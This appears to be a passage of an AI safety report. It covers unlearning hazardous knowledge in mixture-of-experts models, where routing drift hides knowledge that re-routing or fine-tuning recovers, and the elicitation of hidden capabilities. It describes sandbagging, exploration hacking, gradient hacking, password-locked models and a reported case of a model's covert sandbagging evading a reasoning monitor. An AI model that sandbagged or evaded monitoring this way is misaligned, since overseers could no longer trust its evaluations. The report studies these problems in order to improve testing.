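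A third option is to confine the knowledge to removable weights during training. Text on a dangerous subject would update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer could later delete. Deeb and Roger's hidden-birthday model shows why this could work. Only the first half of the layers could change while the model learned the birthdays, so restoring those layers' earlier weights immediately afterward would have removed every birthday completely.

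Confining dangerous knowledge to reserved weights is harder during pretraining, because there is no earlier model to go back to and the network is learning everything else at the same time. Unlabelled dangerous passages would also update the ordinary weights. After deleting the reserved weights, a developer could fine-tune the model on some of the removed facts, test it on the others, and do the same with a model trained on filtered data. If the two models did equally well on the held-out facts, there would be little sign that the knowledge had leaked into the remaining weights.

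## How unlearning can leave knowledge in experts the router no longer picks

In a dense model, unlearning has to change what the neurons compute. Training a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can lower the unlearning loss either by erasing the knowledge from the experts that hold it or by sending the question to experts that never had it.

Suppose a layer picks the highest-scoring expert for each token. On a question about hacking, expert 1, which holds the answer, scores 2.0 and expert 2 scores 1.9. If unlearning lowers expert 1's score by 0.2, the router picks expert 2 and the model gets the question wrong, although expert 1's weights haven't changed. Because expert 1 no longer runs on the question, the unlearning loss no longer trains it, and its knowledge remains in the network but unreached, like the adder in Network A.

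The router is also easier to change than the experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer's router has 128 × 2,048 weights, and all 48 routers together make up about 0.04% of the model. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, point out that these few weights control access to every expert, and found that unlearning objectives put more pressure on the routers than on the experts.

### The first account of the shortcut

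Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first described the shortcut in *SEUF*. They applied four common unlearning methods to two MoE models and two dense ones, and the MoE models generally lost much more of their general ability. To find out why, they recorded which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked for the forget set, which contained texts on hazardous subjects. This model picks 6 of 64 experts per layer for each token, and about 6 to 9 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens. During gradient ascent, the model's choices for these texts overlapped less and less with its original choices. It switched to experts that had little to do with the subject, and unlearning then damaged those experts instead.

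In one experiment, they trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE, and its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing. The experts' weights did not change, so despite the low score, putting the old routers back would restore the original model. However, accuracy on MMLU's general questions also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%, so the new routers did more to damage the model as a whole than to hide one subject.

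### Why freezing the router does not stop the drift

Zhuang and colleagues found that freezing the routers and training only the experts did not stop the choice of experts from drifting. Each router scores a hidden state produced by earlier layers, and training the experts in those layers can change that state.

Suppose the second layer's router has weights (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2. Before unlearning, the first layer outputs (2, 1), so the scores are 2 and 1 and the router picks expert 1. Unlearning then changes an expert in the first layer, and that layer now outputs (1, 2). The same router gives scores of 1 and 2 and picks expert 2.

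Zhuang and colleagues' own method, SEUF, finds the one expert in the whole model with the highest average router share on the forget set. It trains only that expert and its router weights, and adds a penalty, the anchor loss, that keeps the router picking it:

*L*_anchor = ‖*g* − *a*‖²

Here *g* lists the router's shares for all the experts in the layer, and *a* is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. With RMU as the unlearning objective, Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU accuracy after unlearning rose from 35.6% to 53.5%, and its score on the hazardous questions stayed near 25%. The anchor loss may not be the main reason for these results. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, leaving it out lowered MMLU accuracy only from 54.9% to 54.4%, and the model forgot just as much.

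Training a single expert leaves the experts in every other layer unchanged, even though several in each layer served the subject. The altered expert probably disrupts the hidden state that later layers need, rather than having held all the knowledge itself. Zhuang and colleagues tested 400 prompts that an algorithm had optimised to extract forgotten facts about celebrities, and none recovered a measurable amount. They did not test whether further training would recover the facts.

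### Measuring and limiting the drift

Zhu and colleagues measure drift with routing stability, the overlap between the sets of experts that the router picks before and after unlearning:

RS = average of |*S*_before ∩ *S*_after| / |*S*_before ∪ *S*_after|

The numerator counts the experts in both sets, and the denominator counts the experts in at least one of them. If a router picks eight experts and five stay the same, the two sets contain 11 different experts, so the stability is 5/11, or 0.45. If only three stay the same, the stability is 3/13, or 0.23.

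Their method, GRIP, can be added to any unlearning objective. Each expert has its own row of router weights, and GRIP limits how training can change that row. It uses batches of retained text and applies two rules:

- On tokens for which the router originally picked the expert, the expert's score must stay the same.
- On other tokens, the score can change, but it must stay too low for the router to pick the expert.

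The experts' own weights can still change. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B for four objectives. "KL" is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. Zhu and colleagues trained each version until all had forgotten roughly the same amount, though NPO without GRIP never got below 33%.

| Objective | Hazardous questions, without → with GRIP | General questions, without → with GRIP | Routing stability, without → with GRIP |
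|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 26% → 24% | 32% → 51% | 0.21 → 0.94 |
| KL | 28% → 27% | 35% → 58% | 0.42 → 0.94 |
| NPO | 33% → 29% | 48% → 62% | 0.45 → 0.97 |
| RMU | 26% → 24% | 35% → 65% | 0.43 → 0.96 |

The original model scored about 70% on the general questions, so GRIP prevented much of the damage, but it increased training time by 71%. A faster version lets the routers drift during unlearning, then adjusts them once so that they give retained text its old scores again. This version increased training time by 21%, with stability of at least 0.99 and general accuracy of 55–66%. Freezing the routers under RMU gave stability of only 0.57 and general accuracy of 32%, which supports Zhuang and colleagues' explanation.

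Stable routing did not always preserve the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. When the task was to forget news articles, gradient difference destroyed most of that knowledge with or without GRIP.

These stability figures also come from retained text. The fall to 0.21 helps explain why the model lost general ability, but it is not evidence that the router now sends hazardous questions away from the experts that could answer them. Zhuang and colleagues' overlap measurements on the forget set are better evidence of that change in routing.

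GRIP does not directly prevent the shortcut either. Suppose a retained token has the hidden state (1, 0) and a hazardous one has (1, 1). Adding (0, −3) to an expert's router weights leaves its score on the retained token unchanged but lowers its score on the hazardous token by 3. Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint still limits rerouting, because retained and hazardous text share the same router weights. But they estimate that the retained text that uses a typical expert spans only about 50 of the 2,048 directions in which that expert's router weights can move, and the first rule does not restrict movement in the others. How well GRIP works on hazardous questions therefore depends on how closely their hidden states resemble those of retained text.

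Routing drift also appears in much smaller systems. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three small experts to each layer of a dense model and trained it to play 15 characters. When they used gradient difference to remove two characters, the model's use of experts shifted widely for the other 13. But before unlearning, the model had played its characters about equally well with any one of the three experts. If all the experts hold much the same knowledge, sending a question to a different one does not hide that knowledge.

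### Experts that hazardous text uses heavily

Drift is not the only reason that unlearning harms MoE models. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that many of the experts that the forget set uses most are ones that the retain set uses little. An expert learns only from tokens that pass through it, so the training signal it receives from gradient difference is

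signal = −*p*_f *g*_f + λ*p*_r *g*_r

where *p*_f and *p*_r are the shares of forget-set and retain-set tokens that use the expert, *g*_f and *g*_r are the average signals from those tokens, and λ is the weight on the retain set.

If an expert runs on 40% of forget-set tokens and 2% of retain-set tokens, the pressure to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection when λ is 1. Setting λ to 20 would balance the two for this expert, but for an expert that runs on 10% of the tokens in each set, it would make the protection 20 times as strong as the pressure to forget.

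The unlearning method TRACE trains only the experts that the forget set uses unusually often, and gives extra weight to retained tokens that pass through those experts. Plain gradient difference lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's MMLU score from 59.5% to 23.0%. The score was 57.3% when only the selected experts were trained, and 58.2% when the token weighting was added, so most of the improvement came from not training the other experts. In all three cases, the score on hazardous questions stayed within about two points of guessing.

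Experts that the router picks often for hazardous text and rarely for general text probably handle a whole subject, not just its dangerous part. Xie and colleagues found that the routing of ordinary biology and cybersecurity text was much closer to that of the forget set than the routing of general encyclopaedia text was. A general test would use these experts less and could miss a skill hidden in them, but a harmless biology test would probably use many of them.

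### Running the unlearned model with its earlier experts

If unlearning has only sent questions to different experts, sending them back to the original ones should recover some answers. Zhu and colleagues tested this by recording which experts the original model used for each hazardous question, then making the unlearned model use the same ones. Hu and colleagues had no such record and had to guess which idle experts might help.

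The table compares this diagnostic with two prompt changes, which let the router pick experts as usual. All figures are accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The unprotected model appears to be the one unlearned with RMU.

| Model | Usual routing | Original experts | Five worked examples | Questions reworded as poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected MoE | 26% | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
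| GRIP | 24% | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| Dense model | 25% | not applicable | 27% | 28% |

The rise from 26% to 37% is close to a direct demonstration that unlearning left knowledge in experts the router no longer picks. Nobody trained the model between the two measurements, so it could not have relearned the answers.

The recovery is only partial. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of success, a score of 37% means it knows about 16% of them, and 26% means it knows about 1%. Zhu and colleagues do not give the original model's score on these questions, but a newer model of similar size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scores 57.6%. If the original model had scored the same, the old experts would have recovered about a third of the lost knowledge. More knowledge could have survived than this estimate suggests, because unlearning also changed the hidden states that those experts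 receive.

There are other possible explanations for part of the rise:

- **General repair.** The unprotected model had lost about half its general accuracy. Restoring its old choices of experts may have improved its reading and reasoning along with its knowledge of hacking. GRIP had prevented most of this damage, so its model had less to regain.
- **Hints from the original model.** The original model had probably begun to work out the answer in its later layers, and its choice of experts there may partly reflect that answer. Copying those choices could pass on a hint.
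- **Different questions.** The diagnostic covers only questions for which the choice of experts had changed, whereas the score with usual routing seems to cover the whole test. The affected questions may also differ between the unprotected model and GRIP.

As a control, researchers could apply the diagnostic to general questions to see how much of the gain is general repair. As a second control, they could take the expert choices from a different question on the same subject, which would remove any hint about the particular answer.

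Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the unprotected model's score to 38%, as much as the original experts did, with the router choosing freely. So the model could still reach the knowledge without anyone overriding the router. The examples may have changed the hidden states enough for the router to pick the old experts again, or the model may have reached the same knowledge by another path. Recording which experts ran with the examples in the prompt would show which happened.

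GRIP's low recovery depends on training all the experts as well as on keeping routing stable. When Zhu and colleagues kept the routing constraint but trained only one expert, routing stability was still 0.96, but forcing the model to use its original experts recovered 7 points of the lost knowledge. Training all the experts reduced this to 3 points, which they regard as within the noise.

### What a relearning test could add

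Zhu and colleagues say GRIP achieves genuine erasure, but they never fine-tuned the unlearned models to see whether the knowledge came back. Their diagnostic detects knowledge that returns when the old experts run, so it would miss knowledge that unlearning had suppressed inside those experts or elsewhere in the network. A model like Network B, whose adder and blocker both run on every question, would pass the diagnostic even though it still had the skill.

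This matters because relearning brought back so much knowledge in dense models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this weakness to unlearning changing a model's internal representations mostly along their strongest directions, where relearning easily reverses the change.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested whether fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge in other MoE models. They used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction text with the life-science material removed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B originally scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Unlearning with RMU lowered this to 44.1%, and fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%. On the cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning raised the score from 27.5% to 40.6%, compared with 57.6% originally. The biology result is more telling because the fine-tuning data excluded the most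 relevant text.

That much training could still have taught the model something. The study also did not include GRIP or SEUF, and it did not track which experts the RMU models used. The router may have gone back to the old experts, or the experts may have recovered.

Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, is designed to move the knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. It adds eight new experts to each layer, trains the model to send hazardous text through them, and then removes them. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its margin above guessing. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining knowledge to the original experts and to parts that run on every token, such as attention. A light round of RMU then lowered the score to 32.4%, but fine-tuning the model without the added experts raised it to 63.0%. When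 they instead put those experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, the score was 42.8%.

These results make it unlikely that a few bypassed experts hold all the knowledge that unlearning fails to erase. An expert that holds some of it may still run often, because the router can stop picking that expert for questions about hacking but keep picking it for other text. Counting how often experts run would therefore not reveal what unlearning left in them.

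To help locate the knowledge, researchers could fine-tune only the routers on some of the unlearned facts and then test the model on other, unrelated ones. Deeb and Roger split the facts this way in their tests of dense models. If the held-out facts came back, the frozen parts must still have contained them, and changing the route was enough to reach them. If they came back only when the experts were trained too, unlearning had probably suppressed them inside the experts. Running both versions on a model unlearned with GRIP would be a much stricter test of whether GRIP erases knowledge, as claimed, than forcing the model to use its original experts.

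## What an evaluation can say about skills it did not see

When an evaluator reports that a model can't hack, they may mean that it failed 1,000 hacking tasks once each, or that it kept failing after a team spent weeks improving the prompts and then fine-tuned it. Developers and regulators would most like to know that the skill isn't in the weights at all, but that is the hardest claim to support.

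### Four claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Test that supports it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not do the task | Many attempts at varied versions of the task, with a check of the transcripts | A success that the scoring missed |
| Prompting did not bring the skill out | A long search for prompts, with tools, worked examples and repeated attempts | A prompt of the same kind that works |
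| Fine-tuning within a stated budget did not bring it out | Training runs up to that budget, using a method that can unlock deliberately hidden skills | A training run within the budget that works |
| The weights do not hold the skill | The model learns the skill no faster than a model that never saw the subject | Recovery after a change that could not have taught the skill |

The first claim only describes what happened in the test, and even that description can be wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns in its elicitation guidelines (2024) of automatic scorers that make mistakes and software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. Extending the claim to new questions requires statistics, and a thousand trials without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%.

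The second claim depends on how hard the evaluators searched. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to refute the claim by finding one.

The third claim means little unless it specifies the fine-tuning budget: the number of demonstrations, who wrote them, how many weights the training could change, and which learning rates the evaluators tried. Success with a larger budget wouldn't refute the claim, since the extra training might have taught the model the skill. The evaluators should also run the same procedure on a model with a known hidden skill, as METR suggests with password-locked models. If the procedure can't bring out that skill, its failure on the model under test is weak evidence.

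Fine-tuning also isn't a substitute for prompting, which worked better on some of the locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning could miss a skill that any user might find by prompting.

The fourth claim needs a different kind of evidence. Fine-tuning can fail even when the skill is intact, as it did with Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models. An evaluator can show that a skill is present by recovering it without teaching it, for example by rounding the weights or training on unrelated facts. Evidence that a skill is absent is indirect, such as training data that left the subject out or a comparison with a model that never learned it. Theory also shows that no feasible amount of testing can find some triggered behaviours.

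### What prompting and fine-tuning each assume

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly a model in a particular deployment could score on some measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. Elicitation has to produce performance at least as good as anything the model would show in use, or the bound will be too low.

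Many evaluators prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. This is convenient, because one such version serves for every test. Redwood Research breaks the case for it into three steps:

1. The evaluators have listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform. It might be averse to harmful tasks, imitate a less capable human, or sandbag.
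2. Helpful-only training removes most of these, because they also appear during that training. If the training includes some dangerous tasks, for instance, it will probably remove a general aversion to harm.
3. Whatever remains is unlikely.

Sandbagging is the hardest case, because a model could underperform only on the few tests that matter most, and training on other tasks might never expose this. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise, for example, training the locked models not to refuse did not remove their underperformance.

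Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't think of sandbagging strategies, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it does worse on harder problems in the usual way. If a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, its scores will look odd, but if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour. This argument works best for skills whose normal level is easy to predict. Nobody knows how well a model should be able to fool a probe that reads its activations, so a low score on that test wouldn't look odd.

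The first kind of evidence has become much weaker. When Redwood Research wrote its analysis, it thought models were barely capable of this sort of deceptive reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI told two models to underperform on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all the deliberate errors by the older GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging covertly. The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows an ability to sandbag covertly but not a tendency to do so.

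If evaluators fine-tune a model for the specific dangerous task, they have less need to rule out sandbagging beforehand. But they have to assume that any underperformance on the test tasks also appears on the training tasks, and that training removes it. Redwood Research describes several ways these assumptions can fail.

If an evaluation has too few tasks, training can miss the only one on which the model sandbags. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on a random five and test it on the rest. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI models, there is a 50% chance that this task falls in the test half. The model would then never be trained on a task it sandbags, and its low score on the collusion task would look like inability.

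A model can often tell whether it wrote the text it is continuing, so it could imitate human demonstrations perfectly during training and still underperform when it writes a whole answer itself. One remedy is to switch between human and model passages at irregular points in each demonstration, so that the model can't predict which kind comes next.

Training a model on human solutions can teach it to work like a human even when it would do better another way. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model that learned to imitate the experts might lose this advantage.

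Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only reward what the model attempts. A model could deliberately avoid its best strategies, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks evaluators could often counter this by telling the model to try a particular strategy and checking that it does, though someone has to think of the strategy first.

Redwood Research is more concerned about these fairly ordinary failures than about gradient hacking, in which a model would interfere with its own training. It also regards how well elicitation works as an empirical question, and recommends testing methods on models with deliberately hidden skills. Such a test can only check whether a method recovers performance up to a level that researchers have already seen. If no known method can elicit a model's best performance, nobody can build a test model with that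 level of performance hidden in it.

### Training on the evaluation task itself

For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to remove possible sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on correct answers to the same evaluation they will use to measure it. This deals with the problem of too few tasks, because the training covers the behaviour even if the model sandbags only on that evaluation. One demonstration was enough for both of their locked models.

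The training can cause false alarms, since it also improved some harmless models. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 60%, and a harmless model goes from 50% to 65% after training on one demonstration. The developer would be wrong to accuse the model of sandbagging but could still be right to add the safeguards, because a user who can fine-tune the model could get the same improvement. The developer would be overcautious only if the model had learned to pass the test without learning the skill, as when models copied winning moves at noughts and crosses. Testing on problems with different solutions would help to rule this out.

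The need for correct demonstrations is a more serious drawback. In the exercise, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, could supply up to 16 for each evaluation. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Human experts can write demonstrations for many tasks, but this is expensive. The evaluators must then also secure a model they have trained to do something dangerous.

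Some tasks have no correct demonstrations. Nobody can show a model how to design a new kind of pathogen without first designing one, and a skill beyond human ability has no human examples. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear right answers, so their result is weak evidence about open-ended ones. Evaluators can train the model on easier parts of the task that have known answers and estimate its ability on the rest. They can also use reinforcement learning if they can recognise success and the model sometimes succeeds.

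### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice explains one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways.

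The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risks of underestimating a model and of deception such as sandbagging. The elicitation must at least match what relevant malicious users could do, and must match the tools and software the model will have in use. The chapter mentions fine-tuning only as an example method, alongside better prompts and more computing time. But if malicious users could fine-tune the model, as they can when its weights are public, an evaluator probably could not match them without fine-tuning it too.

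Several other provisions affect what an evaluation can find:

- **Access.** Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations, its gradients (the signals that guide training) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same applies to outside evaluators, whom signatories must generally involve.
- **Time.** For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate.
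- **Safety margin.** When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for uncertainties, including the chance that its tests did not bring out everything the model can do.
- **Reporting.** The company must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The access rules matter because someone who can only send prompts cannot support either of the two strongest claims. But the words "as appropriate" let a company decide that a particular evaluation doesn't need gradients, and the Code doesn't specify a minimum amount of fine-tuning.

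Company safety frameworks are also voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as such. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on Risk Reports and sets out how to publish them, choose outside reviewers and give those reviewers access. METR's outline for such frameworks (2025) draws on the Code and includes state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and specified points for new evaluations.

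### What developers report doing

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation requirement with what eight companies reported about their models. "Scaffolding" here means software that helps a model plan, use tools and manage long tasks.

| Company and model | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions |
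| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting, custom training such as helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolding, tools, varied prompts, 10–50 attempts on cybersecurity tasks |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

A blank entry means that a company did not report elicitation, though it may still have done some. The three detailed entries mostly describe prompting, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI's entry mentions custom training, but its system card did not specify which evaluations used it. None of the three clearly describes fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself, which Taylor and colleagues recommend.

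More recent reports still rely on helpful-only versions. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run an influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained version refused to try. Testing only the fully trained version would not have shown whether the model lacked the skill or declined to use it.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with scaffolding and prompting where relevant. It describes the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities and warns that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. A lower bound can't show that a model is below a danger threshold. To get a more cautious figure for biology, OpenAI also counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, this raised the model's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%.

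Counting refusals as successes works for a model that openly declines, but a sandbagging model would give a wrong answer, which counts as a failure. METR's guidelines have a similar weakness. They distinguish "spurious" failures, such as refusals and formatting mistakes, from "real" ones, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Evaluators must fix spurious failures or count those attempts as successes, while real failures still count as failures if a good-faith effort on practice tasks doesn't fix them. This is sensible for an honest model, but a deliberate error can look exactly like faulty reasoning. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

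### When the deployed model differs from the tested one

Evaluators often test a model before the developer compresses it or customers fine-tune it. Either change can alter what the model does by default, so the original test result doesn't apply to the altered model. Rounding the weights or training on harmless text can bring back unlearned knowledge, and pruning could unlock a skill by deleting the part that blocks it.

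Signatories to the Code must update their report on a model if they have reason to think a change has seriously undermined their case for its safety. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If a signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the altered model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities haven't changed.

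The same rule would apply to compression if it materially changed a model's capabilities, but a developer who assumes it only makes the model cheaper to run may never check. General benchmarks are a poor check, because a compressed model can score slightly lower on all of them while regaining knowledge the developer had tried to remove. It is safer to repeat the dangerous-capability tests on the exact version users will run, including tests on any subject the developer tried to make the model unlearn.

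Customer fine-tuning is harder to cover, because a company may run thousands of training jobs and can't repeat a full evaluation after each. Before offering the service, it could fine-tune the model on several typical harmless datasets and check whether any blocked skill returns. It could then run a short test after each customer's job, and a longer one if the scores on dangerous tasks rise.

Even a model that hasn't changed may need retesting, because better elicitation methods can reveal more capabilities in the same weights. Redwood Research recommends rerunning evaluations as methods improve, which works as long as the developer controls the weights. Once the weights are public, a later test might find a dangerous capability, but nobody can withdraw every copy. The evaluation before release therefore has to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

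### Do skills matter if they are costly to bring out?

This effort may seem excessive for skills that hardly anyone will use. If a capable team with full access to a model can't bring out a skill, a less capable criminal with only a chat window probably can't either. Redwood Research makes a version of this argument with a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the people they represent and are probably more skilled, so their failure is good evidence about what those people could do. METR's guidelines are likewise meant only for skills that moderate effort could bring out.

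Some evidence suggests that little capability remains to be found after competent training. On a set of moderately easy tasks for AI agents, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's own training after pretraining had raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points. METR's further work on prompts, tools and extra computation added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase a model's capabilities dramatically once its developer has trained it well as an agent. METR tested one older model with no known hidden skill, so the result is much better evidence about ordinary underperformance than about sandbagging or a deliberate lock.

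The argument from effort holds when every user would have to do all the work of eliciting a skill, but often one person can do it for everyone else. Finding a good adapter may take an expert team weeks, but anyone with the model's weights can then download the adapter and use it. The one Morris and colleagues trained for school mathematics has 13 trained numbers and would fit in a text message. Similarly, whoever plants a password can use it without effort, as can anyone they tell.

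How difficult or expensive it is for people to bring out a skill also doesn't matter if the model itself controls when it uses the skill. A model that sandbags during tests can stop without human help once its inputs no longer look like a test. Redwood Research therefore treats this as a separate problem from human misuse. Even if 100 contractors failed to bring out a skill, the model might still use it on its own.

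For human misuse, the most useful comparison is between the effort needed to bring out a hidden skill and the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that lacks it. If the two are about equal, the hidden skill adds little danger, because anyone able to unlock it could have taught it instead. *Bits That Count* found that bringing out a skill often took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, so evaluators can't assume that a skill ordinary testing missed would be hard to unlock.
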